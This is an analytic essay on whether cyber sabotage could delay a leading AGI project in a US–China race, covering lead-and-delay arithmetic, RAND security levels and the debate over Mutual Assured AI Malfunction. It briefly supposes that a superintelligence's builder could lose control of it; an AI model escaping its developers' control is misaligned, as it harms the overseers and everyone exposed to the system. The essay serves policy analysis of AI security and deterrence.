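# Sabotage delays and the leader's margin in a race to AGI

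## The question, and how to measure a lead and a delay

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across all intellectual work. In several forecasts that place AGI in the late 2020s, the leading project, usually American, is only a few months ahead of the next, usually Chinese. Each government in these forecasts can disrupt the other side's work with cyberattacks. Most estimates of how long such an attack could delay a project range from weeks to months.

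Suppose the leading project is on course to build AGI six months before its follower, and an attack delays it by two months. The follower's schedule doesn't change, so the leader still arrives first, but it has four months alone with AGI instead of six. The first AGI also comes two months later. The attack would be a failure to someone who wanted the follower to win, but a success to anyone who wanted two more months before AGI existed, perhaps to negotiate.

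Neither number in the example is well known. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as open research questions how effective sabotage of an AGI project would be and how long a country would need to reach a given level of AI from a given starting point. The date of AGI is also disputed, though it doesn't change the arithmetic of leads and delays. According to the *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025), the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI have named dates of 2027 and 2028, an aggregate of two forecasting markets gave even odds of AGI by 2030, and a 2023 survey of AI academics produced a median of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition of AGI.

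### Why a few months might matter

A lead of about six months has not been decisive so far. According to Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the United States led China by about that much from 2022 to 2025, while capabilities advanced at a digestible pace. Forecasters who think a lead of that size could become decisive expect the pace to change, because AI would take over the work of improving AI.

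Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use "intelligence recursion" to mean research that AI systems carry out on their own, rather than research by human teams with AI assistance. If it ran ten times faster than human research, a decade of progress would fit into a year. The likely result is superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

The usual measure of this acceleration is the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than with human researchers alone. AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of a race between an American and a Chinese developer, gives the example of a multiplier of 1.5, at which a project gets as much done in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier takes into account the time spent waiting for experiments to run. It covers only better algorithms, which account for roughly half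 of current progress, and leaves out the other half, which comes from extra computing power.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates the multiplier at four milestones. The estimate is 5 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the programming side of AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster and in many cheap copies. It is 25 for an AI that does all of a top researcher's job, also faster and in many cheap copies, 250 for an AI vastly better than any human researcher, and 2,000 for superintelligence. Assuming the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the median dates for the later milestones are July 2027, November 2027 and April 2028.

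A follower six months behind on the same path would get its superhuman coder in September 2027, two months after the leader had automated the researchers as well. The leader would then be doing research at 25 times the unaided human rate or better, and the follower at five times. The gap would still be six months, as in 2025, but the leader would do far more research in that time.

These dates are uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and their 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. A high multiplier also helps less once research reaches diminishing returns. AI 2027 points out that if human researchers would have reached that point after five to ten years, a project running at 100 times their speed would reach it in 18 to 37 days. A follower that reached it a few months later would then close much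 of the gap.

In the meantime, the leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a position so strong that no rival state, even a nuclear-armed one, could effectively resist. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that one state's ability to invent and field new weapons faster than everybody else is a greater danger than any single weapon. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

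There are good reasons to doubt that a lead would bring supremacy. Wildeford and Delaney note that the follower might steal the leader's models, or that capabilities might never jump far enough to open a large gap. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralize nuclear forces whose command systems are isolated from outside networks. Delaney also argues that superintelligence has no sharp threshold, and that getting there a week early does not bring supremacy. A lead in calendar time matters only as a proxy for the gap in capability, and it is a better proxy when research is slow and steady than when it is accelerating.

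### Who attacks whom

Cyber sabotage is a computer attack meant to disrupt or degrade a rival's AI development. Theft also shrinks a lead, but it does so by moving the follower forward instead of holding the leader back.

A follower might attack to catch up, or at least to avoid facing a superintelligent rival alone. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a strong incentive for the side in second place to "flip the gameboard" if America is on track to reach superintelligence three months before China. The leader also has a motive if it expects its rival to be close behind, because slowing the rival widens the gap and gives the leader time to use its advantage or proceed more carefully. In *Security Forecast* (Dean 2025), a background paper to AI 2027, both sides make sabotaging each other a priority and their attacks overlap, so a calculation that counts only one side's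 losses will mislead.

### The lead formula

The leading project is the AI developer, or national effort, closest to AGI, and the follower is the one next behind it. The lead is the calendar time by which the follower would reach a given milestone after the leading project. The delay is the calendar time by which sabotage postpones the victim's arrival at that milestone. For an attack on the leader, and any reply:

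new lead = old lead − leader's delay + follower's delay

In the opening example, the lead becomes 6 − 2 + 0, or four months. If the leader strikes back and delays the follower by one month, the lead is five months. If the leader instead attacks first, delays the follower by two months and suffers no delay in return, the lead grows to eight months.

The follower overtakes the leader only if the result is negative. If the lead is six months and the leader doesn't retaliate, a delay of exactly six months produces a tie. If retaliation sets the follower back one month, the follower must delay the leader by more than seven months to overtake it. Delaney counts sabotage of American AI as significant only if it delays it by at least six months. A two-month delay is well below that threshold, but it would erase two-thirds of a three-month lead.

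The formula assumes that delaying the leader does not also delay the follower. But a follower that learns partly from the leader's work, whether published or stolen, would lose time too, and that loss belongs in the last term even if nobody attacked the follower. The formula also treats the old lead as fixed, although a lead can grow or shrink as research speeds up.

Whether the lead belongs to a company or a country also matters. AI 2027 places other companies three to nine months behind the front-runner. Suppose the closest American competitor is three months behind and the Chinese project is six months behind. An attack that delays the front-runner by five months leaves it one month ahead of China. But the American lead is still three months, because the competitor is now in front. An attack on one company cannot cut the national lead below the second-place company's lead over the foreign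 rival.

### From a slowdown to a delay

An attack can slow a project without stopping it. Forecasts often state this effect as a slowdown, the share of its research speed that the project loses while the sabotage lasts. A project slowed by a share *s* for *T* months does as much work as it would normally do in (1 − *s*) × *T* months, so it falls *s* × *T* months behind. For example, a project slowed by one-third for three months does two months of work and is delayed by one month, provided it then returns to its normal pace.

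Dean makes the same conversion. In January 2025, ten people answered a poll on how large a hacking advantage American AI would need over Chinese AI for sabotage to win the United States at least one extra month of lead within three months. Dean treats that outcome as a slowdown of roughly 33%.

If the slowdown lasts until the milestone, the delay is longer, because the project also runs slowly during the extra time it needs. Work that would have taken *R* months now takes *R*/(1 − *s*) months. With twelve months of work left and a one-third slowdown, the work takes 12/(2/3) = 18 months, a delay of six months.

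| Slowdown | Delay if it lasts three months | Delay if it lasts until a milestone twelve months of work away |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 months (about nine days) | 1.3 months |
| One third | 1 month | 6 months |
| One half | 1.5 months | 12 months |
| Complete stop | 3 months | The project never arrives |

So a one-third slowdown can be a nuisance or can erase a six-month lead, depending on how long the victim takes to recover and how much work remains before the milestone. To delay a project by six months when it has twelve months of work left, an attacker must cut its speed by a third until it finishes, or by two-thirds if it has only three months of work left.

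The "normal pace" in these calculations is the pace the project would have had without the attack, including AI help. Dean therefore measures sabotage as a cut in the victim's progress multiplier. In Dean's example, sabotage holds a project's multiplier to 25 when it would otherwise have reached 27.78, a slowdown of 10%. (Dean's table gives 3% for the same attacker in the same month, so the example illustrates the method and is not a forecast.) A 10% slowdown lasting three months would set the victim back about nine days. That loss is equivalent to about eight months of research at the unaided human rate, but only the nine days can go into the lead formula.

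### How well defended the victim is

The size of the slowdown an attacker can achieve depends partly on the target's security. RAND (2024), an American research organization, defined the commonly used scale, which has five security levels based on the strongest kind of attacker a system could probably withstand. Dean lists the resources that go with each level.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably thwart | Typical resources of such an attack |
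|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million and several months |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | Up to $10 million, a year and about 100 people |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion, several years and about 1,000 people |

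RAND designed the scale around theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI. It does not cover protecting a model's integrity and availability, which are the targets of sabotage. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the five-level scheme to research know-how, again focusing on disclosure. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines the top level more broadly, as a posture that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions. A project's level is therefore a fair guide to which attackers can get in, but a weaker guide to how long they could delay the project once inside.

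### Three views of what sabotage would do

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals can and will disable any project that threatens to dominate them. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined leader, which could rebuild what it lost or move the work elsewhere. Dean forecasts that sabotage will mostly help the project already ahead, because the side with the more capable AI will also be better at hacking.

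## The view that sabotage can hold back a leading project

The main statement of this view is *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They present Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) partly as a proposal and partly as a description of a standoff that already exists. In their view, the AI superpowers can already disable each other's projects, whether or not either government has made MAIM a policy.

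### The argument for MAIM

The argument begins with states' concern for their own survival. Superintelligence might give a single state a decisive strategic advantage, and its rivals could not rely on its good intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend the proposal, give the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. The builder might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies. Even a government with no hope of winning the race therefore has reason to stop such a project before it succeeds.

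Frontier AI projects are also hard to protect. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A project could fix some of this, but doing so would take time and effort that it would otherwise spend on staying ahead.

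Rivals therefore have a motive and an opportunity for sabotage. They may already have the means, because intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. A leader that foresees this may decide that a bid for superintelligence is not worth making.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. But a nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterward, while under MAIM the rival acts first and stops the leader from getting what it was after. The rival doesn't have to admit to the attack, because a leader that expects its work to fail has reason to hold back no matter who is responsible.

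The claim that data centers are vulnerable has gained support since 2025. In March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, damaging the buildings and disrupting their power. According to The Intercept (2026), this was the first deliberate attack on private data centers in military history. But Iran was retaliating in a war, and the targets served ordinary cloud customers.

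There is less evidence that computer attacks could hold back a leading project. A data center that is too big to bury is easy to bomb, but hackers might still be unable to keep it out of action. The lax security that Hendrycks and Khoja describe mainly leaves a company's information open to theft, and a thief who can copy one model may be unable to delay the next.

### The escalation ladder and the missing estimates

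Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an escalation ladder of increasingly severe steps. It starts with covert cyberattacks and moves to overt ones if those fail. The next steps are physical strikes on data centers, which they think would probably be unnecessary, and then threats against things the targeted state values outside AI. The lower steps also serve as warnings, since a state whose project suffers a minor disruption learns that its rival objects and may go further, and it still has time to stop.

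They don't estimate how long any of these steps would delay a project. Hendrycks and Khoja do give one figure for a disruption, saying that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware "for months or years". But unlike a cyberattack, cutting off supplies would take effect slowly, because the leading project would keep the chips it had already installed. Those might be enough if it were a few months from its goal.

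Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will delay destabilizing superintelligence projects for "some years", until states can move to a more stable arrangement with verification. A single delay of weeks or months would be far too short for that.

Rivals would therefore have to keep attacking. Suppose a project has twelve months of work left. To delay it by two years, they would have to cut its speed by two-thirds throughout, so that the work took 36 months. If each attack delayed the project by two months, they would need to succeed twelve times, while the project would have every reason to improve its defenses.

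The threat of sabotage might also delay a leader without any attack. A leader that expects sabotage has to spend money and effort on protection, which Hendrycks and Khoja count as a drain on its research. If stricter security cut the project's speed by a tenth over its last twelve months of work, the project would finish 1.3 months late. A leader that abandoned the attempt would lose far more time. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat would deter a determined leader, and David Abecassis raises a similar objection. The case for MAIM as a way to gain years depends heavily on whether these critics are right.

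MAIM also has a different goal from an attack meant to win the race. Suppose the American project is six months ahead and China delays it by eight. The Chinese project is now two months ahead and, by the logic of MAIM, becomes the next target. If the United States then delays it by eight months, the American lead is six months again, but the first AGI arrives eight months later. A supporter of MAIM could still count this as a success, because both governments would have eight more months to negotiate.

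### Why even a short lead invites attack

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the United States or China might risk a conflict over a lead of only months because that lead could become a leap to superintelligence once AI does the research. On Kokotajlo and Lifland's median dates, the leader's multiplier would reach 250 in November 2027, when a follower six months behind would still have a multiplier between 5 and 25.

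A follower that believed this forecast would do better to attack near the start of the intelligence recursion, when the two sides are still close in capability. If it waited for the gap to show up in weapons, the leader's AI might by then be good enough at defense to keep attackers out. Hendrycks and Khoja accordingly name the recursion as an activity worth deterring. They write that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs were designing the next generation on its own.

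That plan works only if the recursion leaves enough time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, not the days to weeks that critics fear. Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians fit the longer range, putting superintelligence nine months after an AI that can do all of a top researcher's job.

If that period lasted two years, a rival could attack many times, but a delay of a few weeks would take up little of it. If it lasted three months, the same delay would take up a large part of it, but the rival might get only one chance. The rival would also have to notice in time that the recursion had begun. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could push states into early or mistaken attacks, which is one reason they want governments to agree on ways to verify what happens inside each other's data centers.

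### Sabotage at the snowball point

Lisa Thiergart, who wants to prevent sabotage, makes the strongest claim about its timing. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American AI companies to be able to reach the highest security level within three years. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, Thiergart (2025) describes a "snowball point" at which AI takes over critical parts of AI research and each advance starts to speed up the next. Thiergart argues that if the United States and China are nearly level at that point, each has a steeply rising incentive to sabotage the other.

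Thiergart warns that an American project sabotaged at that point "may have permanently lost". She doesn't know how long the project could take to recover and still be competitive: "It might be days, weeks, months."

A project can return to full speed after an attack and still be behind. Suppose an American and a Chinese project are level when an attack stops the American one for a month. If it then resumes its old pace, it will reach every later milestone a month after its rival, unless the Chinese project slows down or the American one speeds up enough to beat its original schedule. So by default, a project that loses first place doesn't regain it. Whether being a month behind would matter is harder to judge. It depends on how much capability the rival gains in that month and whether it uses that capability to shut everyone else out.

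Even a brief outage could decide a close race if the critical interval is a matter of days, but if it is several months, a project could suffer a moderately successful attack and still compete. Thiergart's warning is also strongest for a nearly tied race, since a leader six months ahead could lose a month and still be ahead.

Thiergart is also concerned about covert sabotage that has only a gradual effect at first, but wastes resources and makes the victim's models underperform. A hidden 10% loss of speed would set a project back 1.2 months over a year. That would leave most of a six-month lead intact, but it would put a project that had been tied with a rival behind.

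In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3, with perhaps a few very advanced ones doing some of SL4. On that estimate, capable states could get into most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja also think the companies are vulnerable, but Thiergart wants to close the gaps quickly, while MAIM requires projects to stay vulnerable. If a rival hardened its project while refusing transparency and negotiation, Hendrycks and Khoja would take that to confirm belligerent intent.

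Both sides agree that security reduces productivity. Thiergart says that separating information as strictly as secret government programs typically do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much to be practical. This supports the claim that the threat of sabotage alone can slow a project, although neither source quantifies the slowdown.

### Intervention as a subject for policy

Hendrycks and Khoja expected national security analysts to see these incentives for themselves. By 2026 at least one former official, Jacob Stokes, was discussing intervention in public. Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), he recommends that the United States run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The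 other recommendations include tracking progress toward AGI more closely, opening diplomatic channels on AI with allies and China, and preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

Stokes, however, does not share MAIM's starting point. He thinks building AGI first would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence, and could fail. A government that agreed with him would have less reason to risk an attack over a lead of a few months.

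Most of the attention went to military strikes, which are not in the report's summary or its list of recommendations. At an online event about a week after publication, Stokes said that agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centers. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, an article in the online magazine Futurism, Wilkins (2026) presented the report itself as a call for readiness drills "up to and including" such strikes. Press accounts also attribute passages about bombing data centers to the body of the report, so Stokes may not have introduced the subject at the event. But the report's formal recommendation is to rehearse a decision about intervening, which is very different from proposing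 an attack.

A less publicized passage is more relevant to cyber sabotage. Wilkins quotes Stokes as writing that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". If so, governments would probably turn to cyberattacks well before strikes, which makes it more important to know how much time a cyberattack would gain. The leading state in this passage already has AGI, so sabotage would come too late to postpone it, though it could disrupt the leader's use of AGI or delay the next milestone.

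Critics objected mainly to the idea of strikes. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called bombing Chinese data centers over their possible future use "the height of recklessness". The same charge appears in the headline of *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Guancha (观察者网). Its summary describes AGI as a technological hypothesis and the data centers as civilian infrastructure, and warns of turning technological competition into a shooting war.

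Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect that to change as governments understand the danger. The Guancha article, by contrast, describes American talk of attacking data centers as the provocation, one that China's pursuit of AGI does not justify.

### Exercises and game theory at RAND

RAND has run exercises to test how American decision-makers might respond to an AGI crisis, which *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes. Each exercise brings together 10 to 16 players, chosen for their careers and experience, for two hours with no preparation. In some runs they play the president's senior national security advisers. The players face a crisis that unfolds in two turns and recommend what the president should do.

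*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of "Two Moonshots", a scenario in the series about a race with China. Players first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks for government support.

Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity favored countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Players who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

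Predd and colleagues don't name sabotage among the responses in their main findings. Their exercises are evidence that some experienced people would act against a rival's progress if they believed the first-mover argument. The exercises don't show that those people would order an attack on the rival's models, and participants in a two-hour discussion face none of the risks of a real decision.

Game theory gives a more direct argument for expecting sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China, starting with a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Each side does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. Root therefore finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth.

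The result could change if the two sides expected to face the same choice repeatedly. Each could then threaten to answer sabotage with sabotage, and the threat might keep both cooperating, much as Hendrycks and Khoja hope deterrence will lead to agreements. But a project that expects to win outright has little reason to fear retaliation in later rounds. The dilemma also exists only if the attacker gains more from sabotage than it loses. If a cyberattack delayed the victim by just a few days and risked serious retaliation, a government might do better not to attack.

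## The view that sabotage would not stop a determined leader

Critics of MAIM generally accept that rival states would sabotage each other's AI projects. They doubt that the attacks would stop a government determined to finish, or that fear of them would deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to four of the critiques in September 2025.

The most systematic critique of MAIM is David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds MAIM weak or doubtful on nearly all of them. Several of the conditions concern the red line, the threshold a state must not cross if it wants to avoid an attack.

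| Condition for deterrence | How MAIM measures up, according to Abecassis |
|---|---|
| A state can't get what it wants without crossing the red line | Fully automated AI research is a very late place to draw the line and leaves little margin for error |
| Rivals can monitor the line | Foreign governments would struggle to follow capabilities that developers themselves can't predict |
| Rivals can communicate the line clearly | Progress comes in small steps, and no single step clearly crosses it |
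| The attacker is believably able to act | Sabotage would probably delay a project without making it fail |
| The attacker is believably willing to act | Doubtful for open attacks, though starting with small ones may help to show resolve |
| The threatened cost outweighs the gain | A delay is a small cost next to possible world dominance |
| The targeted state responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain, since fear or ambition could overcome caution |

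### Damage that a project can repair

Abecassis expects developers to notice interference with a training run, because they track the model's performance closely. They could then go back to the last good version and lose only the work done since. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild a destroyed data center or move the training elsewhere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that severe, targeted damage from cyberattacks has been rare, even in wars involving states with leading cyber forces.

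Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He calls this a limited sample, and it is also weak evidence about real attacks because whoever runs an exercise decides how much damage each attack does.

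If sabotage slows both projects by the same percentage, the leader's position does not get worse. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and sabotage slows both projects by 10% until they finish. Both finish later, and the gap grows from six months to about 6.7, because the follower's last six months of work take longer.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need to prevent superintelligence to be useful. Even if a rival is determined to race no matter what, small attacks would still serve as warnings, and threats aimed specifically at fully automated research might push the rival toward less dangerous methods.

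Changing its research method could delay a leader more than many cyberattacks would. If a leader kept humans in charge of its research, and so worked at a progress multiplier of 5 instead of 25 for three months, it would fall 2.4 months behind its original schedule. But anyone who makes this reply largely concedes the critics' point about repair, because the reply relies on the leader's fear of what might come next and gives no reason to think that the damage from a cyberattack would last.

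In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether fear of an attack would be enough to make a state halt its AI program. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, they argue that a state that halts its own program loses about as much as one whose program is destroyed in an attack, so it gains little by giving in.

If sabotage would only delay the leader, giving in to the threat is the worse choice. A leader that is six months ahead and expects a two-month delay would still reach AGI four months before its rival if it ignored the threat. If it stopped, it would give up both its lead and the project.

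Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that a state would carry on at all costs if it foresaw the full series of escalating responses. They may be right, but in that case it is the threat of later, harsher steps that deters the state. Their argument doesn't show that cyberattacks alone could hold a leader back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that deterrence could slow AI progress for a while but not halt it permanently, because better algorithms and chips will keep reducing the need for huge data centers. They still think a temporary delay could be valuable, because it would leave more time to work on safety. Their objection matters for the hope that MAIM would gain several years, but much less in a race that will be over in six months, while both sides still depend on the data centers they have.

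### Whether a small lead is worth attacking

Wildeford and Delaney also question whether either country would have a motive for sabotage. If China stays about six months behind the United States and AI improves at a manageable pace, neither country comes to dominate the other, and neither has much reason to risk an attack. A follower might prefer to spend its effort on keeping up. Delaney thinks China could count on staying close behind, especially if it can keep stealing American models, though its shortage of computing power might make it fall further behind even with the same models.

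Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they expect a leap to superintelligence once AI does the research. This is a good answer if research accelerates that much. We can't tell from the record of 2022 to 2025 whether it will, because humans still did most of the research in those years.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, gives a different reason to doubt the leap. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and to arrive in some fields well before others. Many of its benefits would then take years to become real advantages, because people would have to validate the discoveries and manufacture the products. On this view, a leader could be six months ahead in AI research and gain very little military power from it.

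Mazarr's argument concerns the actual value of a lead, but governments act on their beliefs about it. He accepts that either side might try to undermine the other if it expected a sudden loss of position, but he sees little sign of that so far. He writes that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If that remains the Chinese view, a lead of a few months won't provoke much more than the spying and hacking that already go on.

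### The risk to the attacker

An attacker also has to consider how the victim would retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could increase their fear of nuclear war by committing in advance to massive retaliation.

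Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for dominance is itself the aggressive act, so sabotaging it is self-defense. But the sabotaged leader decides whether to retaliate, and it would be very unlikely to accept that it had been the aggressor.

One of their examples also works against them. As evidence that vague threats can deter, they note that American generals have suggested a nuclear response to a destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and that no rival has taken down the power grid. If a vague threat protects the grid, a similar one might protect data centers from sabotage.

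The danger of retaliation is probably lowest for minor cyberattacks, which Delaney describes as already normal between rivals. But an attacker that keeps its attacks small to avoid a response will probably cause only short delays. Delaying a leader by many months would require the kind of damage that a government is most likely to retaliate against.

Better defenses would make this choice harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect large projects, perhaps with state backing, to have much higher security than today's companies and to use many AIs to find and fix their own weaknesses. If such projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state might wrongly conclude that its rival was training the most advanced AI yet in a particular data center, fire on it, and risk a nuclear war.

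Mazarr doubts that even missiles would work, because he thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This objection is stronger against a plan to end a rival's AI program than against a plan to delay one project, which may depend on only a few sites. Delaney notes that computing power is still very concentrated. But the fewer sites an attacker hits, the more places the leader can move its work to.

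MAIM includes an answer to the worry raised in *Against racing to AGI*, though Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss that paper. They want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, so that milder forms of sabotage remain possible. Delaney adds that the time a leader spent on hardening might let China catch up.

That restraint would suit a leader that wanted a stable balance, but one determined to win would have strong reason to harden its AI infrastructure anyway, and some of MAIM's critics recommend doing so. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse and protect its AI infrastructure so that nobody can successfully attack it. Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also proposes greater resilience, both to deter conflict and to protect American progress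 from disruption.

### Choosing the moment to strike

AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney warn that a leader could advance in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line, as it does for attacks on the power grid.

Leaving the line unclear is a reasonable way to make a leader cautious, since a leader that doesn't know where the line is may stay well back from it. But it doesn't help the attacker, who still has to pick a date.

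To sabotage effectively, the attacker must know how far the leader has got. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that neither government is likely to know this reliably. (The article appeared in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits.) Governments can count chips and data centers, but progress also comes from new algorithms, new model designs and better use of data, which are harder to see. Senior American officials said they were surprised when, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with far less infrastructure than American companies used.

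Arnold lists other obstacles. Progress may come in bursts that are over before spies can report them. The work is spread across many laboratories, at least a dozen in the United States alone. A state that fears sabotage may also put out false information to make its project look less advanced. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States might deliberately make its progress hard to judge.

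Arnold thinks China can track American progress more easily than the United States can track China's, because security at American companies is lax and an open society is easier to spy on. In the usual scenario, with an American leader and a Chinese attacker, the attacker would therefore have better intelligence. But it could learn only what the developers know, and Abecassis notes that they can't predict how good their next model will be at a given task and often improve a model considerably after its main training. A spy with access to every document might still misjudge the timing by months.

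An error of three months in the follower's forecast could waste an attack entirely. Suppose the leader will automate its research on December 1, but the follower expects this on March 1 and plans to attack two months earlier, on January 1. The leader will already have passed the milestone by then, so even an attack that stopped all work for six months would not delay it.

The attack might still delay later milestones or make the new system harder to use, but it would face stronger opposition. According to Mazarr, Rehman and colleagues think that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could prevent the strike. Automated research comes before superintelligence, so the leader might not be that safe in January, but its AI would be improving quickly.

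A follower that expected the milestone too early would harm its attack less than one that expected it too late. Suppose the follower expected the milestone on September 1 and attacked on July 1, but the leader was actually on course to reach it on December 1. A two-month stoppage would still delay the milestone to February 1, provided the leader couldn't make up the lost time. The early attack would give the leader longer to do so and to improve its defenses against another attack, but a follower unsure of the date would usually do better to attack too early than too late.

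Sabotage that works gradually causes less delay the closer the leader is to the milestone. If it cuts the leader's speed by a third until the work is finished, the remaining work takes 50% longer. An attacker that believes the leader has six months of work left would expect a delay of three months. If only three months of work are left, the delay is six weeks.

A three-month error matters more if the intelligence recursion is fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median dates put only four months between an AI that can do a top researcher's whole job and one vastly better than any human researcher. A follower that learned of the first AI three months late would have one month to prevent the second. If the gap were two years, the follower would still have 21 months. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply that the recursion would probably take "months to years" is reassuring only toward the upper end of that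 range.

Delaney points out that the speed of AI progress also affects the motive for an attack. If AI advances too quickly, China may not notice in time, and if it advances too slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. Delaney estimates that an attack would be both worthwhile and possible to time only if the advance takes months to years.

The pressure to strike early is also dangerous because a state might misread its rival's intentions. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips, assuming that China is pursuing superintelligence, and preparing to sabotage the effort, when China only wants to offer a national cloud computing service. Each side might also attack because it expects the other to attack first.

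Hendrycks and Khoja argue that any race to superintelligence would produce such mistakes, with or without MAIM. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not make rivals' projects easier to see, but an attacker would still have to judge when to strike. Their remedy is verification, which Abecassis considers circular because MAIM uses the threat of sabotage to secure inspections, but without inspections a state can't tell when to carry out the threat.

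He would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Rivals can see these more easily, and a misjudgment of three months would matter less if superintelligence were still years away. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that better transparency could support earlier red lines with wider margins. An earlier line would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI, and a state would have to accept that loss, or impose it on others, while the danger still looked remote.

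### A short delay and an empty threat

Critics often combine the claim that sabotage would cause only a short delay with the claim that the leader wouldn't believe the threat. The length of the delay depends on the leader's defenses, its spare computing power and how fast it can recover. Whether the leader believes the threat depends on what it thinks its rival can do and would dare to do.

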